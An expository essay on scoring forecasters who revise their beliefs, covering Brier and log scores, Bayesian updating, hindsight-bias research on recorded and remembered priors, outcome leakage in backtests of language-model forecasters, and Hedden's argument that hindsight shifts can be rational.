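# Scoring forecasters who update on evidence when their prior beliefs are uncertain

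## What is being scored when a forecaster changes their mind

Forecast scoring compares the probabilities that people gave for future events with what then happened. Meteorologists began it to check weather forecasts. Economists, psychologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict elections, wars or new technology, later adopted it. In the simplest case, a forecaster gives one probability for an event, and a formula turns that probability and the outcome into a score. But most forecasters revise their probabilities as they see new evidence, sometimes daily, and some could not have said at the start how confident they were. Anyone scoring such a forecaster must first decide which of several numbers to score, and against what standard.

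### Two scores for one forecast

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks "yes" is. The question resolves when someone establishes the answer, which then counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a guest asks Mara whether her brother Daniel will arrive for dinner by seven, and she says 60%. The question resolves at seven.

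The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for the worst possible. Mara gave a 60% probability to Daniel arriving in time, so she scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if he does and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he is late. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, measured in bits, and higher is better. She gets log₂ 0.6 = −0.74 bits if Daniel arrives in time. If he is late, she gets log₂ 0.4 = −1.32 bits, because she gave lateness a 40% probability.

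The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gave a 1% probability to something that then happened has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of −6.64 bits. If she had given it 0%, her Brier score would be 1 and her log score would be minus infinity.

Scoring conventions vary. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every figure above. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) put a minus sign before the logarithm so that lower is better for the log score too. They also note that, among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

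A score means little on its own. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −1 bit, so those scores are the baseline for an uninformative forecaster. Even a better score may not show skill. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post for the Metaculus Journal, imagines an oracle who advertises a Brier score of 0.085 and a king who wonders whether she answered only easy questions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general rule that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

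### Why reporting one's belief is the best policy

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra suffice. Let q be Mara's belief that Daniel will be on time and p the number she reports. By her own reckoning she will score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so she expects

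q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. If she believes 60%, she expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.28 from reporting 80% to sound decisive. The log score, where higher is better, also favors honest reporting, because she expects −0.97 bits from reporting 60% and −1.12 bits from reporting 80%.

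Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. One is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. Mara would then expect a penalty of 0.48 from an honest 60% and only 0.40 from a report of 100%, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would round her forecasts to 0% or 100%. Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 to stop forecasters from gaming the grade, and, by Waghmare and Ziegel's account, John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

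The guarantee is only that the forecaster expects no gain from switching to another number, given what she believes now, or by her "current lights" as Pruss (2026) puts it. Her beliefs may still be foolish. The guarantee also applies to a single moment, and Pruss goes on to consider an agent who will receive more evidence later. Honest reports on Monday and Friday can both satisfy the condition even if nothing that happened in between justified the change.

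The incentive to report an exact belief is weak near the optimum. If Mara believes 70% but says 60%, her expected Brier score worsens by only (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. She therefore gains little from working out her belief more precisely, which is one reason a sincere forecast can be imprecise.

### Revising by Bayes' rule

At half past six, Daniel texts Mara, "Leaving now." She estimates that she gets such a message by that time on 80% of the evenings when he arrives by seven and on 20% of the evenings when he is late. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore 80/20 = 4.

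Revising a probability by Bayes' rule after learning something goes by the name of conditioning. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis equal to its old probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write that down once for "on time" and once for "late", divide one line by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels. What remains is the odds form:

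new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Mara's 60% corresponds to odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 12 to 2, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, about 86%.

The absence of a message would also have been evidence. If none had arrived by half past six, her odds would have fallen by a factor of 4, to 3 to 8, or about 27%. Before half past six, she should have put the chance of a message at 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and 56% of 86% plus 44% of 27% equals her original 60%. This illustrates the martingale property, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Statistical tests of rational updating, such as those in Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), rely on this property.

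Mara's two reports, 60% and 86%, are enough to work out that she treated the message as four times as likely if Daniel was going to be on time as if he was going to be late. They aren't enough to work out whether four was the right factor, because that depends on Daniel and his messages.

### Three numbers behind one answer

"What Mara believes" covers three quantities, which we have so far treated as a single known one. The dinner can make all three differ.

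Her stated prior is 60%, the probability she put on record before the evidence or the outcome was known. Her underlying opinion is the degree of belief that this number was meant to express. Suppose she can win a prize by betting either that Daniel will be on time or that she will draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. She prefers to bet on Daniel when 65 of the balls are red, and on the draw when 75 are. Her opinion therefore seems to be near 70%, and she said 60% because it sounded suitably cautious about her brother. The evidential support is how probable the evidence available at the time made the event, whatever anyone believed. Mara's diary lists Daniel as on time for 7 of the last 20 dinners. If nothing sets this evening apart, the evidence supported about 35%.

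A scoring rule evaluates only the 60% that Mara reported. If Daniel walks in at ten to seven, she scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.42 she would have scored by reporting 35%. She was still overconfident in the sense Dorst uses in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), meaning that she was more confident than she should have been. Dorst points out that someone who is 50–50 on a fair coin is not overconfident when it lands tails. He uses separate symbols for the credences a person has and the credences their evidence warrants, because someone can know the first and be unsure about the second.

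The underlying opinion is the most contested of the three. In *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, Dorst argues that a person pressed for a number may say 75% without being sure that 75% captures their opinion exactly, since the true figure might be a little higher or lower. One reader replied that there is no such hidden figure. If the forecaster answered honestly, the number they gave was their probability, and finding the right answers after an exam does not show that one knew them during it. The reader has a strong case when it comes to grading. A judge can hold people only to what they said, especially since psychologists have repeatedly found that people who know an outcome overstate how strongly they had expected it. The reply is less convincing as a description of minds. Mara's choices between bets were facts about her before anyone asked for a percentage, and they fit 70% better than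 60%. Research that treats forecasts as beliefs has to assume that the gap between the stated number and the underlying opinion is small. Atanasov and colleagues openly assume this, calling forecasts a reasonable proxy for beliefs and relying on proper scoring to keep forecasters honest.

### The first forecast, the revision and the final forecast

Mara's husband Tom has also read the diary. He starts at 30%, sees the same message, agrees that it is four times as likely if Daniel is going to be on time as if he is going to be late, and announces 86%. He and Mara have the same final forecast, so they get the same score if Daniel arrives by seven.

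| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast (evidence supported 35%) | 60% | 30% |
| Factor by which the odds moved (message warranted 4) | 4 | 14 |
| Final forecast | 86% | 86% |
| Brier score of first forecast if Daniel is on time | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Brier score of final forecast if Daniel is on time | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Tom's first forecast was close to what the diary supported, and Mara's was 25 points too high. Mara then changed her odds by exactly the factor that the message warranted. Tom should have moved from odds of 3:7 to 12:7, or 63%, but he went to 86%. Mara also ended at 86%, though her error came from her first forecast and not her revision. The diary and the message together supported about 68%, so both final forecasts were too high.

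A single evening's outcome doesn't show any of this. It even ranks the first forecasts the wrong way round, with 0.16 for Mara and 0.49 for Tom. Scores averaged over many dinners would correct the ranking. If Daniel really is on time for 35% of dinners, always forecasting 60% gives an average Brier score of 0.29, and always forecasting 30% gives 0.23.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, grade revisions separately because single outcomes depend partly on luck. They showed language models a forecasting question, then a dated news item, and compared the change in each model's probability with the change in the aggregate forecast on Metaculus over the same period. They worried that if the event happened, scoring against the resolution alone would favour a model that blindly guessed 100% over one that held a justified 55%. That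 is true for one question, but over many questions the scoring rule favours honest reports. Someone who believes 55% expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.45 from reporting 100% and 0.25 from reporting 55%. However, many of the events people most want forecasts for happen only once. Grading against the crowd has a different risk, because if the crowd overreacts to a headline, models are graded against too large a change. Yuan and colleagues accept that the crowd is a stand-in for rational updating, not the truth.

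Most tournaments do not score a forecaster's starting forecast separately from later updates. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, which the research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, scored competitors for every day a question was open. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes how the organisers averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then averaged across questions. This gives forecasters a reason to start early and keep their forecasts current, but a poor start followed by a prompt correction can earn the same average as a mediocre forecast that never changed.

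The same tournament suggests that starting well and revising well are partly different skills, which a single average score does not separate. Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 of its forecasts on almost 500 questions. Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better. Those who revised often were also more accurate, and they improved over time.

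### What one number leaves out

Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about one's own probability or about what the evidence supports. Mara has the first kind when she cannot tell whether her opinion is nearer 65% or 75%. She could have the second kind if one detail in the diary were different. In the changed diary, Daniel was on time for 7 of the last 20 dinners, but for 4 of the 5 since he moved to a flat nearby. Even if Mara trusts every entry, she may not know how much the older dinners should count, and so whether the diary supports 35%, 80% or something in between.

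Dorst uses the term for this second kind and gives a small model of it, in which a person's evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for some thesis but leaves a one-in-four chance that it supports only 0.6. Weighted by their chances, the two candidates average 0.675, not the 0.7 the evidence supports. A forecaster in that position can report the correct probability without revealing that she is unsure what her evidence supports, or even what her candidates average.

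A simpler pair of cases shows why a score cannot reveal such doubts. Someone drawing a ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls are red gives red a 60% chance. Mara thinks Daniel is equally likely to be a guest who is on time 40% of the time or one who is on time 80% of the time, so she also gives a 60% chance that he will be on time. Brier and log scores depend only on the report and the outcome, so the two forecasters get the same score if both events happen or if neither does.

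Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a scoring formula that would reward forecasters for honestly reporting their whole spread of candidate probabilities, as proper scores reward honesty about a single probability. They concluded that there seems to be none. In the bag and brother examples, both forecasters expect a "yes" with probability 60% but hold different spreads. For any given report, the score can depend only on whether the answer was yes or no, so both forecasters expect the same score from it. No formula can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report their own spread.

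The two 60% forecasts respond differently to evidence. Drawing a red ball and putting it back leaves the forecast for the next draw at 60%. If Daniel turns up on time, Mara should lean towards the punctual hypothesis and raise her forecast for the next dinner to 67%. Her 60% was less resilient, meaning that the same kind of evidence moved it further.

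## Fixing the prior before the outcome is known

To grade Mara's 60%, a judge has to know that she said it before Daniel's text arrived. If she wrote nothing down, the judge has to ask her, and by then she will know whether Daniel was late. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know the outcome tend to remember their forecasts as closer to it than they were. The judge therefore has to take her stated prior from a record made before the outcome.

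### What the record must contain

A usable record of a prior contains its value, the date, the exact wording of the question, the rule for resolving it, and the information the forecaster used.

Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability because judges can interpret them differently. If Mara's note says only that Daniel will "probably" be on time, and he is, a judge who reads "probably" as 55% gives her a Brier score of 0.20, while one who reads it as 90% gives her 0.01.

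Mara's forecast needs a recorded time because she moved from 60% to 86% at half past six. Without one, the 86% could be mistaken for a forecast she made at lunchtime. Her rivals' forecasts need times too, since whoever forecasts last has usually seen the most evidence.

Loosely worded questions often leave a condition unstated. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to forecast what would come of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. They pointed out in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) that none of the listed outcomes could have happened if Nixon had cancelled, which was a real possibility when the students answered. A student who thought the China trip was 80% likely to go ahead, and a meeting with Mao 75% likely if it did, could honestly have answered 75% if she took the question to assume the trip would happen, or 60% if she didn't.

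The same study shows why a question needs a resolution rule. When later asked which events had happened, the students often disagreed with one another and with the press. In 8.3% of their answers, they said that an event had happened without any publicity. Some questions were also harder to settle than others. Anyone can check whether Nixon announced that his trip was a success, but people can disagree about whether it was one. A good rule specifies which source will be used to settle the question and on what date.

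Recording the information behind a prior protects the forecaster from a judge who has seen more evidence. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray that clearly shows the growth, testifies that the first should have seen it. The record also helps the judge grade revisions. If Mara's 60% already took account of Daniel's promise to leave early, she learned less from his text than a stranger would have, and a judge who still expects her odds to rise by a factor of 4 counts some of the evidence twice.

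A complete entry for Mara might read: "Friday, 6.00 p.m. I give a 60% chance that Daniel will be inside the flat by 7.00 on the kitchen clock. The forecast is void if we cancel dinner. I based it on the diary of the last 20 dinners, and he hasn't sent a message yet."

### What memory does to a forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth's students gave a probability between 0 and 100% for each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip. Weeks or months later, the researchers surprised them with a second questionnaire, in which they had to give the same probabilities again. Students who could not remember a probability were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. In a last questionnaire, the students indicated which of the events they believed had happened.

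The researchers compared the probabilities that 116 students had originally given with the ones they later recalled giving. About three-quarters of the students mostly overstated their probabilities for events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly understated theirs, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. Overstatement probably became more common with time, rising from 67% of students after two weeks to 84% after more than three months.

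Those percentages count people, but a scorer also needs to know how far the probabilities moved. Fischhoff and Beyth took the typical remembered probability for each original probability and fitted lines through these values. According to the lines, a student who had said 50% remembered about 73% if she thought the event had happened and about 39% if she thought it had not. Scoring the remembered probabilities would give Brier scores of 0.08 on the events that happened and 0.15 on the others, instead of 0.25 on both, so a forecaster with no knowledge would seem to have quite a lot. The lines are rough because some of the points they were fitted to came from five or fewer judgments.

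The students also forgot that some events had surprised them. Going by their own reports of what happened, 10% of the events they had called impossible occurred, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Yet almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred. A forecaster who reviewed her performance from memory would find few mistakes to learn from.

Making a forecast without keeping a record of it gave little protection. Another 64 students, who had missed the first questionnaire, estimated what they would have said before the trips. Fischhoff and Beyth compared these estimates with the typical forecasts of the students who had answered in time, and found a shift in about the same proportion of people.

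### Recalling a forecast and imagining one

The Nixon study let students report either what they had said or what they would have said. Psychologists now usually separate these two questions. In what Roese and Vohs call the memory design, each person makes a forecast, learns the outcome and tries to recall the forecast. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome and tries to answer as if it had not, and the experimenter compares its answers with those of a second group that does not know the outcome.

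Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) is the classic study of the second question. In its first experiment, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. The other four groups each read a different outcome as the true one, so most of these students read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Among the English-speaking students who read about that war, those who read of a British victory gave it a probability of 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, the students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than those who read no ending.

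Nobody in that experiment had to disregard the ending, so part of the rise could have been legitimate learning. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which he asked students to disregard the ending.

| What students who had read an ending had to do | Students in the experiment | Average rise in the probability of that ending |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the probabilities from the passage | about 370 | 10.8 points |
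| Answer as they would have done without knowing the ending | 80 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered | 94 | 8.7 points |

Asking readers to disregard the ending reduced the shift by only a point or two, too little to distinguish from chance. Some results differed from the average. In the second experiment, students who read that the British won gave that outcome a 30% probability, almost exactly what Hebrew-speaking students who weren't told the outcome had given it in the first.

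Warning people about hindsight bias may not reduce it. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) about a city that decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. Participants were told to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood had been above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A third group was given the same facts as the second and was also told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

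More recent evidence is less uniform. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave the same participants both kinds of task and found a shift in each. They also reversed the usual order, asking participants to judge first with the outcome in mind and then as if they did not know it. Participants lowered their probabilities in the second judgment. People can evidently set aside some of what they know, but the lower probabilities may not match those they would have given before learning the outcome.

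Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments in hindsight and in foresight, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Because the results vary so much, a judge cannot recover the stated prior by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from a recollected forecast.

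The shift is also smaller among people who know the task well. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, report this result from Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 meta-analysis of 128 studies, with a correlation of 0.42 after a correction for sampling error.

Experts have this problem too. Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts of political and economic events from experts who averaged twelve years in their fields. According to a summary of his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), many of them later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Experts who drew on many sources and distrusted grand theories, whom Tetlock called "foxes", misremembered less than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Tetlock could catch the errors because he had kept the original ratings, and he remarked on how hard it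 is to tell people they were wrong when they think they were right.

### How people rebuild a forgotten forecast

*Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* calls the evidence that motives cause such errors generally weak, and the best-specified explanation does not require them. A judge who catches an error of this kind may still suspect vanity, and Roese and Vohs do list motives among the causes, including the wish to avoid blame and to see the world as orderly.

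Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias*, proposed that people who cannot retrieve an old judgment make the judgment again, using knowledge that changed when they learned the outcome. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the model with a man called Peter, who bet on Al Gore to win the 2000 American presidential election and later remembered picking George W. Bush.

In the model, Peter goes through what he knows in order of how much he trusts it, and stops at the first item that separates the candidates. He starts with the economy, but he does not know which candidate it favours. Next is charisma, which he thinks Gore lacks, but he has no view of Bush's. Neither man is a sitting president, so that item does not help either. The last item is the party in power, which is Gore's, so Peter picks Gore.

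Months later, Peter has forgotten the bet and goes through the same list again. Bush has since won, and Peter has come to think of him as charismatic. Charisma now separates the candidates, so Peter stops there and concludes that he must have picked Bush. The outcome filled a gap in the knowledge he used to reconstruct the bet, but did not alter his memory of the bet itself.

To test the model, Hoffrage and colleagues compared people who were told the right answers with people who were not. The questions were about pairs of foods, and the relevant knowledge was how much fat, protein and so on each food contained. The study needed the no-feedback group because people misremember some of their answers anyway, and only the extra movement towards the truth counts as a hindsight shift. The working-paper version of *Hindsight bias* reports that feedback shifted people's knowledge towards the right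 answer. The model explained 75% of the cases in which a recalled answer had moved, whether towards the truth or away from it. Helping people to recall what they had known beforehand reduced the shift.

That last result is a practical reason to record what the forecaster knew as well as her number, because the list makes her reconstruction more accurate if the number is lost. In computer simulations, Hertwig and colleagues also found that the shift shrank as a person's original knowledge became more complete. Even false beliefs reduced it, presumably because they left fewer gaps for the person to fill using the outcome.

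Hoffrage and colleagues regard the shift as a by-product of useful learning, and some philosophers argue that it can be reasonable. A scorer still needs the number the forecaster gave, which even a reasonable reconstruction can get wrong.

### Which kind of hindsight changes a score

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have predicted them ("I knew it would happen"). They add that there is still little evidence for separating the levels.

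Memory distortion corrupts a score directly because it changes the number that goes into the formula. If Daniel arrives on time and Mara remembers saying 80%, her Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.04. A written record prevents this. Even if Mara later insists that Daniel was bound to be punctual, or that she had always known it, her score stays at 0.16.

Recording the forecast does not stop knowledge of the outcome from biasing the judge's other estimates. A judge who thinks the outcome had to happen will overrate how strongly the evidence supported it, and so may call a sensible 35% forecast too cautious. Someone who thinks the outcome was easy to foresee will blame a forecaster who did not foresee it. These beliefs can also mislead anyone trying to reconstruct an unrecorded forecast.

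A forecaster who sincerely says that nobody could have foreseen an outcome may still overstate how strongly she expected it herself. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, both before and after learning it. Their ratings fell afterwards, by 12.6 points for foreseeability and 8.5 for inevitability. But the expectations they recalled were 7.2 points closer to the outcome than their original ones.

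Hindsight can be more reliable than this. In *Hindsight bias redefined*, Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) ran four experiments in which people watched videos or read short stories and estimated the likelihood of an ending at several points along the way. They compared these estimates with hindsight judgments of the same moments. The hindsight judgments had errors in timing, but they reproduced both the overall trend of the original estimates and the rate at which those estimates had risen. People knew that they had once been uncertain, and the researchers called "knew it all along" a misnomer.

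That is encouraging for someone who wants to know whether a forecaster started out unsure and became confident. It is less helpful for scoring, because tournaments often average a forecaster's daily scores. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. A forecaster says 50% for the first five days and 80% for the next five, so her average Brier score is 0.145. If she remembers both numbers correctly but thinks she moved to 80% three days earlier than she did, the score calculated from her memory is 0.082.

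### Reconstructing a prior that nobody recorded

When there is no record of a forecaster's prior, documents from before the outcome was known are the best place to start estimating it, because the outcome cannot have altered them. Emails, meeting notes, bets, insurance purchases and contingency plans may indicate how likely someone thought an event was.

However, the person who collects the documents usually knows how things turned out, and that knowledge can affect which facts seem relevant. In his first experiment, Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got 4.3 from students who had read no ending, 5.8 from those who had read of a British victory and 4.1 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory. A collector who knows the ending will pick out the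 documents that point to it. It is safer to fix a rule first, such as including every message that the forecaster sent about the subject in the month before the event, and then include everything that fits the rule.

Documents can also show how likely an outcome was without showing how likely the forecaster thought it was. Hertwig and colleagues discuss Robert Falcon Scott, who died with his companions on the way back from the South Pole in 1912. The historian Roland Huntford later treated many of his decisions as blunders. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, compared the expedition's diaries and letters with seventeen years of modern Antarctic weather data. She concluded that a very rare cold spell had defeated a plan that would have worked in a normal year. Her work bears on how good Scott's chances were, but to learn how good he thought they were, a judge would need his own words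 from before he set out.

The next step is to give the documents to raters who do not know the outcome and ask each what probability the forecaster seems to have held. The raters must not know the outcome because it could sway their estimates. Students in Fischhoff's third experiment had this kind of task, guessing what uninformed people had thought, and knowing an ending moved their guesses by 8.7 points. The person who briefs the raters should also remove anything written after the event and avoid hinting at why the case is interesting.

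For a famous event, all raters will already know the outcome. Roese and Vohs report that people show less hindsight bias after considering other explanations for what happened, so these raters could first write down how the event might have turned out differently. For an obscure event, a judge could use Fischhoff's design and tell different raters different outcomes. Any resulting difference in their estimates of the forecaster's belief would measure how much hindsight distorts those estimates.

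The raters will still disagree, and the judge should keep their disagreement as a range. Suppose that Mara never gave a number, but wrote to her sister at five o'clock, "He'll probably make it, but don't put the rice on yet." Three friends who don't know when Daniel arrived read this as 55%, 65% and 75%. If he was on time, Mara's Brier score is between 0.06 and 0.20. Tom recorded 30% and scores 0.49, so Mara beat him anywhere in that range. A neighbour who recorded 65% scores 0.12, so the judge can't rank her against Mara, whose range includes that score. Using only the middle estimate would have produced a tie that the evidence doesn't support.

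### Language models that may already know the answer

Researchers who test language models as forecasters run into the same problem. The cleanest test is to ask a model open questions and wait for them to resolve, which can take months or years. Most researchers therefore run backtests. They choose a past date, try to restrict the system to what people knew then, and ask about events that have happened since. If the model learned about those events in training, it is being asked, like Fischhoff's students, to answer as if it had not learned the outcome.

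*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can get into a backtest, including through the model's training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end. They publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked for the date Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October. Still, the example shows that a model's answer that it has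 no record of an event is weak evidence that the event was missing from its training data.

Search can also reveal later events. Many forecasting systems look up news articles, and the researcher limits the search to pages from before the chosen date. But pages change after publication, and their sidebars and comments can carry later news. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

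The choice of questions can also reveal answers to a model that never saw any later news. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no. A model given the date of the test can work that out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another revealed their answers this way.

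Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. On one set of yes-or-no questions written from the news, even simple classifiers with little forecasting ability were right more than 80% of the time.

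Leaked forecasts cause a different kind of error. Many test questions come from public prediction sites, where people may have discussed them for years. A model that has read those pages can copy the crowd's probability, and a researcher may then wrongly report that it forecasts as well as people do.

Paleka and colleagues' remedies for leaked outcomes all limit what the system can see or which questions it gets, and none relies on telling the model to ignore information it already has. They suggest treating a model's release date as its real knowledge cutoff, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. For search, they suggest sources with reliable dates and older or simpler ranking methods. They would keep a question only if the researcher could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. A filter that discards pages with later news helps, but it may also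 remove an article that was misleading until someone corrected it. The model then avoids a mistake that a forecaster at the time might have made.

Unlike Mara, who cannot return to six o'clock on Friday, a model can still give a real prior years after an event. If it was released before the event and its weights (the numbers set by training) have not changed since, it contains no information about the outcome. The system around it must also add no recent information, and the question still needs careful wording because whoever writes it now knows the answer.

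## When it is reasonable to conclude that one expected the event

The hindsight shift is the rise in someone's estimate of how probable an event was beforehand, once the event has happened. Psychologists usually count this shift as an error, but in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that a rational person would often show it too. He starts with a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was, given what a railway company knew beforehand. If she knows that a train derailed, her estimate tends to be higher, and she is more likely to find the company negligent.

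Hedden accepts the usual reasons for calling this a mistake. Evidence can mislead, so an event that happened may still have deserved a low probability. And whether the train derailed doesn't affect how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to a derailment. But the juror doesn't know how strongly it did and has to estimate it. The derailment can help her, because it bears both on what evidence the company had and on what that evidence supported.

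### What evidence there was

Participants in the study behind this example read expert testimony about the causes of derailments, a safety board's declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal. An employee who had worked on the line for years would have noticed things that aren't in these documents. Hedden argues that the derailment is evidence about these missing observations, since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.

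Suppose the juror thinks it equally likely that the staff had noticed warning signs and that they had not. The evidence would have supported a 20% chance of derailment if they had noticed signs and a 2% chance if they had not. Averaging these, she estimates that the evidence supported an 11% chance before she hears the outcome. A derailment is ten times as likely if the staff had noticed signs, so when she learns that one happened, she raises her probability that they had noticed signs to 10/11. Her estimate of the chance that the evidence supported then rises to about 18%.

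The juror must assume that evidence tends to point towards the truth. Hedden thinks that anyone who denies this will end up doubting nearly everything, but he allows for exceptions. If the juror learned that an evil demon had been planting misleading clues, she should lower her estimate when she hears of a derailment.

This argument doesn't help when the judge already has all the evidence in question, as Fischhoff's students did when they judged from a short passage.

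### What the evidence supported

Hedden imagines someone who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten her statistics course. She can't remember how to write one step of a regression formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. She thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right, so she is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer.

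Then she learns that he did. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the first version rises from 50% to 99.9%, and her estimate of the probability the data supported rises from 50% to 99.8%. The data haven't changed, but she now has good reason to think she knows how to interpret them.

In everyday cases, the estimate changes less. The changed version of Mara's diary left her unsure how strongly it supported Daniel's being on time. If she thinks it is equally likely to have supported a probability of 35% or 80%, her estimate is 57.5%. If he then arrives on time, she should raise her estimate of what the diary supported to about 66%.

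Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, explain the general principle with a coin. If learning that a coin is biased towards heads would make you more confident that it will land heads, then seeing it land heads should make you more confident that it is biased towards heads. This is because the bias and the outcome are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. Similarly, if learning that your evidence strongly supported an event would make you more confident that it would happen, then learning that it happened should make you more confident that your evidence strongly supported it.

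The argument works only for someone who is unsure what her evidence supports. One could object that a perfectly rational person is never unsure of this, because she could work it out by reasoning alone. Hedden replies that people who shift would then be irrational only because they can't see all the consequences of what they know, and that shifting would still be the right response to that limitation. He also doubts that perfect logical ability would settle how much weight a simple explanation deserves compared with one that fits the data better. Finally, he uses a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that someone put a drug in her coffee that causes unnoticed logical mistakes in 99% of people. She shouldn't assume that she is in the immune 1%, so even she should doubt her correct proof. Hedden doesn't claim that these replies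 are decisive, and his argument about missing evidence doesn't depend on them.

If he is right, courts that hide outcomes from jurors may be making verdicts less accurate. In *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin had already argued that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. She proposed a framework for deciding how much weight to give such evidence and when a judge should let a jury hear it.

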